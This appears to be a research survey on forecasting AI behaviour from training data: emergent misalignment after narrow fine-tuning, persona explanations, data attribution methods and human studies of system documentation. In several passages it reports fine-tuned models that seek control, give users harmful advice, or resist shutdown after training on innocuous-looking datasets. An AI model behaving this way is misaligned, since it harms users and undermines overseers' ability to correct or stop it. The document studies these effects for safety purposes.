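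Even data with no harmful content can lead to some misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88 per cent of coherent answers to standard test questions were misaligned in models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent in models fine-tuned on scatological ones.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), knowing more about a model's earlier training did not help much to predict its behaviour after fine-tuning. The study compared four models whose original training text differed. Some were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning, but this was not a reliable sign of resistance, because all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

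Even a correct forecast of the overall rate of misbehaviour would not show what form it will take. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

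### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what a language model learns before fine-tuning. To predict the text in its original training data, the model has to learn how people and characters of many kinds write, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then favours any change that makes such advice more likely, including a shift towards writing like a character who gives bad advice about everything.

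They tested this with sparse autoencoders, which some teams also used in Anthropic's auditing contest. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

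*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant part of the model's internal activity before any misaligned version exists, which addresses the concern that the patterns only describe a model that has already gone wrong. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives a possible reason why training would favour a broad change over a narrow one. It found that models can learn to misbehave only on the subject of the training data, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

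Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. If all these models had taken on the same villainous character, fine-tuning should have changed them internally in similar ways. They compared the directions of these changes on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misalignment got worse. This is good evidence against one universal "evil" direction. A weaker persona explanation could still be true, in which different data strengthen different characters, and Wang and colleagues did find several relevant patterns.

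The choice between these explanations affects which systems a supervisor should worry about. A flight controller trained from scratch in a simulator has not learned from stories about villains, so the persona account gives little reason to expect emergent misalignment in it. Emergent misalignment would be more plausible in a drone that uses a language model to plan its missions.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

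*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is the most direct evidence that people who know about a system's training can miss what that training will cause. But the experts had never seen the effect, and a natural objection is that such results are surprising only until someone understands the mechanism.

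Li and colleagues make this argument by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far the model's internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

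These correlations support the reply less strongly than they seem to. A network processes its input in many layers, and Li and colleagues report the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after seeing the outcomes, though they also show that the relationship holds across many layers. In addition, their method predicts which prompts will get the worst answers from a model trained on a dataset already known to cause misalignment, but someone deciding whether to use a new dataset would need to know whether it causes misalignment at all.

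In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on that kind of prediction. The researchers wrote more than 5,000 questions, each about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. The AI systems received a description of the model and 100 of the training examples, but not the outcome.

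Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The 17 leading AI models they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When the fault appeared in exactly half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 per cent. The models' training text probably included accounts of emergent misalignment, so having read about the effect does not seem to be enough to predict when it will appear.

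Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that did much better, scoring 0.801. One AI model searched the dataset for harmful patterns, and a second rated how strongly those patterns pushed towards each fault. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it. The researchers fitted the formula to results from weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets.

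The forecasts were useful but far from certain. Chen and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.134 for their forecaster. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. About 22 per cent of the test cases were positive, so always forecasting 22 per cent would score about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). The study measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and its datasets had only 1,000 examples each.

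The result partly supports the reply. The training data did contain information about the outcome, and the forecaster could extract it without training the target model, but only by using the results of many earlier fine-tuning experiments. A developer of an unusual drone would have few comparable results.

There is much less evidence about human forecasters. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) says that neither leading AI models nor human annotators can effectively predict unintended behaviour from the training data. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked seven PhD students working in the field to predict models' accuracy on tests from written descriptions alone. Across 140 predictions, their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from always guessing the mean. However, predicting test scores is a different task from predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

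Researchers can sometimes predict the results of their own experiments. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied which rules a model keeps during its original training. The researchers saved their predictions in a version-control system, which records changes to files, before the relevant data existed or before they had read it. The one prediction for an early pilot failed, but all four for the main experiments succeeded. We would expect this pattern if the reply is right, but the researchers had designed the experiments and chosen what to predict.

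A fairer test would give people who understand these explanations a new dataset and a full training record, and register their forecasts before anyone trains the model. A second group would receive only the model's earlier test scores. Developers could start collecting similar evidence in the pedigree record, since Gilbert and colleagues already want designers to write down what they expect of a system. If the drone's developer entered a forecast before each fine-tuning run and the result after it, and kept the wrong forecasts in the record, a licensing authority could see how accurate the forecasts usually were.

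## Can the influence of training data on behaviour be calculated?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular output. Most are based on what the model would do if it had trained without a given example. A developer can find this out by removing the example and retraining, but testing each of a million examples this way would take a million retrainings. Attribution methods try to estimate the result with less computation, often from a single training run.

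### Removing one number from five

We can work through the estimate by hand for a very small model. It trains on the numbers 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30, and it has one parameter, *θ*, which is always its prediction. Training chooses the *θ* that minimises the total error, where each number *z* contributes ½(*θ* − *z*)². This is the mean, 14. If we remove the 30 and retrain, the prediction falls to 10.

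To estimate this without retraining, we give the 30 a weight *w*, which is 1 when the number is in the data and 0 when it is out. The prediction is then the weighted mean, (40 + 30*w*)/(4 + *w*). An influence function measures how fast the prediction changes when *w* moves slightly from 1. This rate is the gap between 30 and the prediction, divided by the total weight, or (30 − 14)/5 = 3.2. For the estimate, we assume that the rate stays the same until *w* reaches 0, so the prediction falls by 3.2, to 10.8. The rate actually rises as *w* falls, reaching (30 − 10)/4 = 5 at *w* = 0, so the estimate is 0.8 too high.

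The same estimate comes from two quantities that we can also define for a neural network. The gradient is the slope of one example's error as the parameter changes. For the 30, it is 14 − 30 = −16. The curvature is how quickly the slope of the total error changes with the parameter. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so the total is 5. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the estimated change, −16/5 = −3.2. This estimate is inexact only because it uses the curvature for all five numbers. Without the 30, the curvature is 4, which gives the exact change, −16/4 = −4.

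This error matters less in a large dataset. With 999 tens and one 30, the estimate would be 10.00002 instead of 10. The error matters more when we remove several examples and add up their separate effects. In the original five numbers, the estimated effect of removing one of the tens is +0.8. Adding this to the −3.2 for the 30 gives an estimated prediction of 11.6 after removing both, but the true answer is still 10.

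A network has many parameters, so its gradient is a list with one slope for each. Its curvature is a matrix, called the Hessian and written *H*, which records how the slope for each parameter changes as any other parameter moves. If *φ* is the behaviour we are measuring and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the error on example *z*, the formula is

change in *φ* when *z* is removed ≈ ∇*φ*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*).

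From right to left, the gradient ∇*ℓ* gives the pull of *z* on the parameters, *H*⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇*φ* converts that change into a change in behaviour. For the five numbers, the product is 1 × 1/5 × (−16) = −3.2.

Hampel developed influence functions for statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The formula is hard to apply to neural networks because one with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. It also assumes that training has reached a true minimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rarely train networks that far, and that the usual mathematical fixes can leave the formula estimating something other than the effect of removing an example.

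### Checking the estimates by retraining

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid the formula. The developer trains many copies of a model on random subsets of the data, then fits a simple function that predicts the output from which examples each copy trained on. With subsets of four from our five numbers, copies that include the 30 predict 15 and the one that leaves it out predicts 10, so the estimated effect of the 30 is 5. With subsets of three, it would be about 6.7. The estimate depends on how much other data is present and requires many training runs.

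Most of the faster methods use one trained model and simplify the formula. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices, while TRAK and TrackStar also compress the gradients. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and approximates each one. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training and calculates the influence function exactly.

Researchers check these methods by retraining the model without different random sets of examples and comparing the actual outputs with the estimates. The usual score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the results in the right order and 0 means it did no better than guessing. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on subsets of a collection of Wikipedia articles and compared the methods on 50 test passages.

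| Method | Rank correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom had reported similar success on other models. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

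MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and this has to be repeated for each behaviour. For the reconnaissance drone, attributions for all 210 conditions and pairs of conditions would take as much computation as 630 to 1,050 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single output of the image classifier, but they take little extra time for each additional output.

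MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the developer removes more data, as it did when we removed two numbers from five. The high scores apply to one particular model, because Ilyas and Engstrom kept the random seed and the order of the data the same in every retraining. A drone trained with a new seed might respond differently to the removal of the same flight.

MAGIC and SOURCE need copies of the model saved during training, which the publishers of a parent model may not release. Without those copies, a developer who starts from the parent model can apply these methods only to the later fine-tuning. If the drone's image network came from such a model, trained on public street photographs, the developer could trace a mistake to the desert flights used for fine-tuning but not to a street photograph.

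Retraining hundreds of times is impractical for larger models, so Quirke and colleagues used a simpler check on a seven-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it partly on text related to biological hazards, then used MAGIC to find the words that contributed most to its knowledge of the subject. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of words raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10 per cent. This is good evidence that MAGIC found words that mattered, but it doesn't show that MAGIC ranked them all correctly.

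### Influential examples and relevant ones

The training examples ranked as most influential may have no obvious connection with the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one on a full set of text and one on the same text without a particular grammatical construction or fact. They checked whether three fast attribution methods could find the removed text. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

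Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied what makes attribution fail. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70 per cent. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10 per cent and EK-FAC found 45 per cent. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

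Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and the methods average their scores with those of all the other words. The usual measure of error makes this worse because it multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the word stating it keeps only a hundredth of its gradient. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

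Repetition also creates a problem that better scoring cannot solve. If 50 flights all taught a drone to hold its course in steady wind, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would correctly receive a low score even though the group produced the behaviour. To measure the group's influence, an analyst would have to estimate the effect of removing all 50, which requires knowing beforehand that they belong together.

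Attribution can still help a developer correct a fault. When no formula describes the behaviour, Quirke and colleagues' software can use scores that another AI model assigns to whole answers. In 2025 Jaburi and colleagues used the software to find the training examples that had caused emergent misalignment. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as removing the examples picked by a leading classifier of harmful text. But the researchers already had a misaligned model and knew which behaviour to trace.

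### Finding matching text

Tracing tools look for training text that resembles an output, but they don't estimate what the model would do without that text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments on which a language model trains. The tool finds the longest passages of an output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by shared keywords. The search is fast because it uses a sorted index of the data's token sequences.

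A match shows that the model trained on the passage, which is useful for checking a quotation or a suspected copy. It doesn't show that the output depended on that passage, since the model might have produced a common phrase without it. The absence of a match is also weak evidence that a document had no influence. For example, the number sequences that passed on a fondness for owls contained no text about owls. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but in passages longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke up the match and the true source no longer ranked first.

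Simple matching can still beat causal attribution at finding the source of a fact. Keyword search did well throughout the experiments by Yu and colleagues because the facts they invented had distinctive names. A similar search of a drone's archive by location, wind speed or image could find the flights most like tonight's with little computation.

### Forecasting a named trait before training

Attribution starts from a trained model, but a developer choosing data would prefer to know its effects before training. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025, offer one way to estimate those effects. They use a model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract the vector for a trait from a plain description of it.

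The software finds a direction for flattery by instructing the model to flatter in one set of conversations and to be frank in another, then subtracting the average activations in the second set from those in the first. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar method, with 150 examples in each set.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 1) when it is frank. The difference is (2, 0), so the flattery direction lies along the first activation. The developer runs the proposed training answers through the model and compares their average activations with those for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the training answers average (2.5, 4) and the model's own average (1.5, 2), the data lies 1.0 further along the flattery direction, because only the change in the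 first activation counts. The developer would therefore forecast that training on this data will make the model more flattering, but would need results from earlier datasets to know how much more.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well such directions predict the side effects of training. They fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time, for 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. If two values had similar directions, training on one should have strengthened the other. Persona vectors are among the methods based on activations, the best of which had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so activations contained information that the descriptions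 did not. However, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Methods of this kind could reach at most 0.89, because they give each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on the first value can affect the second differently than training on the second affects the first.

Inferring one trait from its opposite is also risky. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of a model on different traits and compared how their activations had shifted. All the shifts pointed partly the same way, mainly because of an effect common to all fine-tuning. After the researchers removed this common part, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits. A shift away from caution would therefore be weak evidence of a shift towards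 recklessness.

*From Data to Behavior* proposes a different kind of automated forecast. The method averages the model's activations over the training examples, then adds this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The altered answers are used to predict how the model would answer after fine-tuning on those examples. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each item as its favourite.

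| Item | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed a near-total change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, so the method would probably do worse where nobody knew the outcome. Its advantage is speed, as the panda forecast took about seven and a half minutes on one processor and fine-tuning took 42.

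A forecast may also predict a model's test results without predicting its behaviour in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster's ratings to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a collection of real post-training data. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the study's multiple-choice questions, but a separate audit of their behaviour showed little benefit. Other forecasters don't address misbehaviour. *TuneAhead* (2026), for example, uses a short trial run and statistics about the dataset to predict how well fine-tuning will work, and warns against using the method as a safety filter.

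### Forecasting a behaviour that nobody named

All these forecasts require someone to name the trait first. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test without a named trait in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for datasets that look like ordinary training material but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each.

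For a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol chose the likely side effect from the list of eight behaviours. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so a random choice was right half the time. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86 per cent. But 67 per cent of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so a forecaster who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer, and it picked the search's target behaviour in only 57 per cent of trials.

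In an open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggested four possible side effects without seeing the list. An AI model judged that none of the suggestions matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets, and that at least one came close for the rest. This suggests that an AI model can sometimes anticipate a behaviour that nobody has named for it. But the score counts partial matches and does not penalise false alarms, so a developer who used the method might have to investigate many wrong suggestions. Ye and colleagues also chose the eight behaviours themselves and measured them in answers to single questions.

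Their results do support recording the data in detail. Of the datasets they found using one small model, 72 per cent had the same side effect on all five other models they tried, so the effects depended largely on the data. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, only 53 per cent did. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect even when the researchers fine-tuned the same model again.

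### Robots and agents that learn by acting

Researchers already use influence functions to choose training data for robots. *CUPID* (2025) applies them to demonstrations that a robot learns to imitate, and *TUCO* (2026) uses them to select simulated demonstrations for training real-world robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a version that estimates the effect of adding a new demonstration as well as removing an old one. One difficulty, as *CUPID* points out, is that training measures how closely the robot copies each action, while the robot's users care whether it completes the task. A drone could copy every turn to within one degree and still drift into a tree, because small errors add up over a flight.

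Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it collects next. Suppose a drone crashes in a gust early in training and then avoids windy areas, so it never practises in gusts again. We could ask what it would have learned without the crash if every later flight stayed the same, or if the later flights changed too. In the second case, it might have practised in gusts for weeks and become good at them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that such questions have different answers when the learner shapes its own data, although they have the same answer when the data is fixed.

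*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) makes the problem manageable by looking at one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of experience and then trains on it, so the batch is fixed while the calculation runs. The method can estimate which experiences made a chosen action more likely, but, as *BXRL* (2026) notes, it misses how those experiences affect the data the agent collects in later rounds. In the drone's case, the method would count what the drone learned from the crash but not the effect of avoiding practice for weeks afterwards.

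*D'BEAST* (2026) traces the decisions of simulated driving agents to bad experiences in their training logs. It replays the log exactly, except that it removes either a whole training step or only the penalty for the bad event. For the drone, this could separate the effect of the crash penalty from the effect of everything else in that step. But the drone still can't collect different flights, because the log is fixed. All these methods also start from an action, a decision or a measure of success that someone has chosen, and none seems to have been shown to predict a behaviour that no one has specified beforehand, for a robot or a reinforcement-learning agent in a new situation.

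### What a supervisor's record could gain

Suppose the developer wants to know what the drone will do over the reservoir. Attribution can't start until the developer has run images of water through the network, and the developer can already predict the drone's behaviour from the speed estimate this test produces. Attribution could add a reason to trust or doubt that estimate. If it was accurate but depended mostly on a few training flights over rippled sand, the developer might suspect that the drone was following ripples and would fail over calm water. Nobody has shown that such inferences are reliable, but the developer could check this one with a single flight over a calm lake.

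A persona vector would be harder to use on a drone. The developer might extract a direction from pairs of cautious and bold flights, then measure new training data against it. A supervisor could not interpret a boldness score of 0.8, but a tester could use it to decide which manoeuvres to try first. The supervisor's summary could then include the test results, such as how close the new version flies to buildings.

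These uses would require the developer to archive more than the training data. MAGIC needs the order of the examples, the random seed and copies of the model saved during training. A preview from activations needs the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the developer discards these once the drone enters service, nobody can later calculate which flights led it to turn towards a pylon.

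## Do people predict a system better after reading its record?

Even if a record contains predictive information, supervisors have to find, understand and remember it while they are busy. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether they can. It compared people who had read about an autonomous aircraft with people who had practised alongside it and people who had done neither.

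### A six-page document and a simulated aircraft

Sixty university students and faculty members, all with some video game experience, played a game in which a person flies one reconnaissance aircraft and a program flies another. The pair search a map for targets, work out which are hostile and identify the hostile targets' weapons. An aircraft has to fly within a weapon's range to identify it, which risks damage. The program normally flies to the nearest target, but the player can tell it what to look for and where, or steer its aircraft directly. The program's aircraft withstands damage better than the player's, so it makes sense to give the program the dangerous work.

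The researchers divided the players into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document, in the style of a model card, about the program's path planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another had a practice round with the program. The control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone played four rounds of four minutes each, then answered three questions about what the program would do in particular situations.

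| | Document | Practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Will it choose a distant cluster or one nearby target? (% correct) | 60.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 |
| Will it make a detour for targets near its route? (% correct) | 80.0 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| Will it favour an area with six more targets than the others? (% correct) | 45.0 | 47.4 | 30.0 |
| Average game score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
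| Standard deviation of game scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |

The readers answered an average of 0.35 more questions correctly than the control group, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.37). If each person's three answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference would run from about −0.15 to 0.85 questions, so the document may have had no effect or a large one. By the time of the quiz, the control group had also watched the program for four rounds, so questions asked straight after the reading might have shown a bigger gap.

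The results for the question about areas are the least encouraging for documentation. The program favours a quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more targets than the next best, so the correct answer was no. Only 9 of the 20 readers answered correctly, even though the document covered the program's decision rules. Most participants said the program's two formulas for setting priorities were too complex to use during the game.

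The document did change how people played. Readers and the practice group sent the program to identify weapons more often than the control group did (*p* = 0.021), especially in the first two rounds. The control group began to adopt the same strategy later. Many readers searched for targets themselves and left every weapon to the program. This strategy reliably earned about 1,300 points, but the program could not identify all the weapons alone in four minutes, so these players gave up the bonus for finishing early. The best players earned that bonus by taking some of the risk themselves, although many who tried this lost more points to damage than they gained. Average scores were almost the same in all three groups. The readers' scores varied less, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

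Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document led people to adopt a good strategy fastest and then to become too attached to it. A pedigree record could have a similar effect. A supervisor who reads "plan routes around water" might send the drone on a long detour around every pond.

Readers also steered the program directly more often and used its automatic mode less than the other groups did. The practice group reported significantly more effort and frustration, although overall workload did not differ significantly. All three groups were similarly aware of the aircraft's positions and condition. The researchers also gave participants a trust questionnaire but report no results from it.

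The program followed fixed rules that the researchers had written, and it had no training data, reward or training history. The study therefore tests documentation in general, not a training pedigree. The document could state the program's rules, but a reader of a pedigree record has to infer a system's likely behavior from its training. If readers struggled to apply a written rule, they would probably find making that inference harder.

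### Describing the training data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed people information about training. They rewrote parts of a datasheet as questions and answers for ordinary users, covering how the developers collected the data, whom it represented, its recommended uses and its known problems. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then showed a revised version to 27 more.

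The 27 participants each read about four imaginary systems. The explanations for two of them, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, described data with obvious faults, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics. The explanations for the other two, one that recommended university admissions and one that recognised speakers, described fairly balanced data. Median trust, on a scale from 6 to 42, was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with faulty data. Median fairness ratings, on a scale from 4 to 28, were 22.5 and 17.5 respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

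Readers may have noticed the faults and adjusted their trust, and 22 of the 27 said in interviews that the contents of the explanations had affected their trust. But the faulty data always belonged to the same two systems, and people may trust a program that recommends bail decisions less than one that recognises voices, whatever its data. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered trust overall.

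The study also cannot show whether anyone's predictions improved, because the systems were imaginary and had no behaviour to predict. One participant noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were Canadian, and said they could "easily predict" errors from this. That may be right, but a researcher would need a real admissions system to check.

The other five participants said they trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation. This matches the National Academies committee's concern about explanations that add no meaningful information. Anik and Bunt (2023) later warned in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* that these explanations can do harm as well as good, and proposed using them to study how the harm arises.

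Readers' opinions may also be a poor guide to what a record should include. After the first interviews, Anik and Bunt removed the question about how the dataset's owners maintain it, because participants had rated the answer low on usefulness. But if a drone's developer keeps retraining it on updated data, that answer would help a supervisor judge whether the rest of the record still applies.

Two other studies concern people who build or adjust systems. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) interviewed six machine learning developers and tried out possible tools with 31 participants. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) gave healthcare experts a dashboard that described both the training data and the factors behind the model's predictions, citing evidence that describing both is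 more useful than describing either alone. Three of Anik and Bunt's participants, all with machine learning experience, also said they could not judge fairness without knowing how the system reached its decisions.

A supervisor could also learn a system's training history by taking part in the training. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020) tested whether taking part affects trust, using 40 infantry Marines and a small ground robot. All of the Marines drove a virtual version of the robot through buildings in a video game. Half believed they were training the real robot, while the others thought they were only learning what it could do. The real robot then appeared to search a building by itself, but an operator was secretly driving it.

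Yurkovich recorded how often the Marines looked at the robot's screen, how well they did on a separate counting task, and how they rated their trust. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups. He did not ask the Marines to predict the robot's actions, although he could have asked both groups what it would do on entering the next room. The set-up suited such a question because the hidden operator had noted how each "trainer" played, such as whether he searched a room around its edges, apparently so that the robot would seem to have learned from him.

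Yurkovich describes earlier work in which Gutzwiller and Reeder found that people chose search plans from a human-trained program more often than plans from a program that had learned alone, yet said they trusted the human-trained program's plans less. People's reported trust may therefore be a poor guide even to their own choices.

### Describing where a system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested something closer to a supervisor's short summary. They had 225 people recruited online each label 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, others saw an AI system's suggestions, and a third group saw the same suggestions plus a warning whenever an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong. For example, a review with more than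 three exclamation marks carried a warning that the AI was right on only 20 per cent of such reviews.

The researchers made up the AI's suggestions so they could control its errors. The suggestions were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw both suggestions and warnings were more accurate than people who worked alone. The difference was not significant on the satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90 per cent accuracy. But adding warnings to the suggestions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers. Many people who saw only the suggestions accepted the AI's misidentifications of these birds, and people who also saw the warnings corrected more of them.

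The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult reviews, although they contained enough information to do so. A review is either real or fake, so reversing a suggestion that is right 20 per cent of the time gives an answer that is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's suggestions on ordinary reviews and reversed them in both difficult groups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right. Accepting every suggestion would have given 22, and participants averaged fewer. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The instruction "Choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than a percentage, which is a reason to put an instruction beside each prediction in a supervisor's summary.

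People who saw the warnings corrected more of the woodpecker errors, but the warnings made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. Anik and Bunt, by contrast, found differences in trust but no evidence of better prediction. Evaluators who measured only trust could therefore reject a useful record or accept a useless one.

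Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that people relied on the AI more for items without a warning, because the warnings made its errors seem confined to a few known groups. The evidence for this is weak, since people's accuracy on those items was not significantly higher than with suggestions alone. If the effect is real, it helped in this experiment, where the AI was right on 95 per cent of the items without a warning. It could be dangerous in a new situation, where a warning may be missing only because nobody has tested the system there.

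### What people expect without a record

A supervisor without a record still forms expectations from what they have seen the system do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

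For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, software could predict many of the changes from the text of the questions. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. The software estimated the average chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. They give an example of how a more capable model can be worse for its users. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and always get right answers. If the same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, they may trust it with all three subjects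 and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

The results gave this concern some support. GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. For users who required 99 per cent confidence, it matched them worst, at 0.379, while a much smaller model, Alpaca, scored 0.392. That gap is small, the models are now old, and the expectations in this comparison came from software that imitated the participants.

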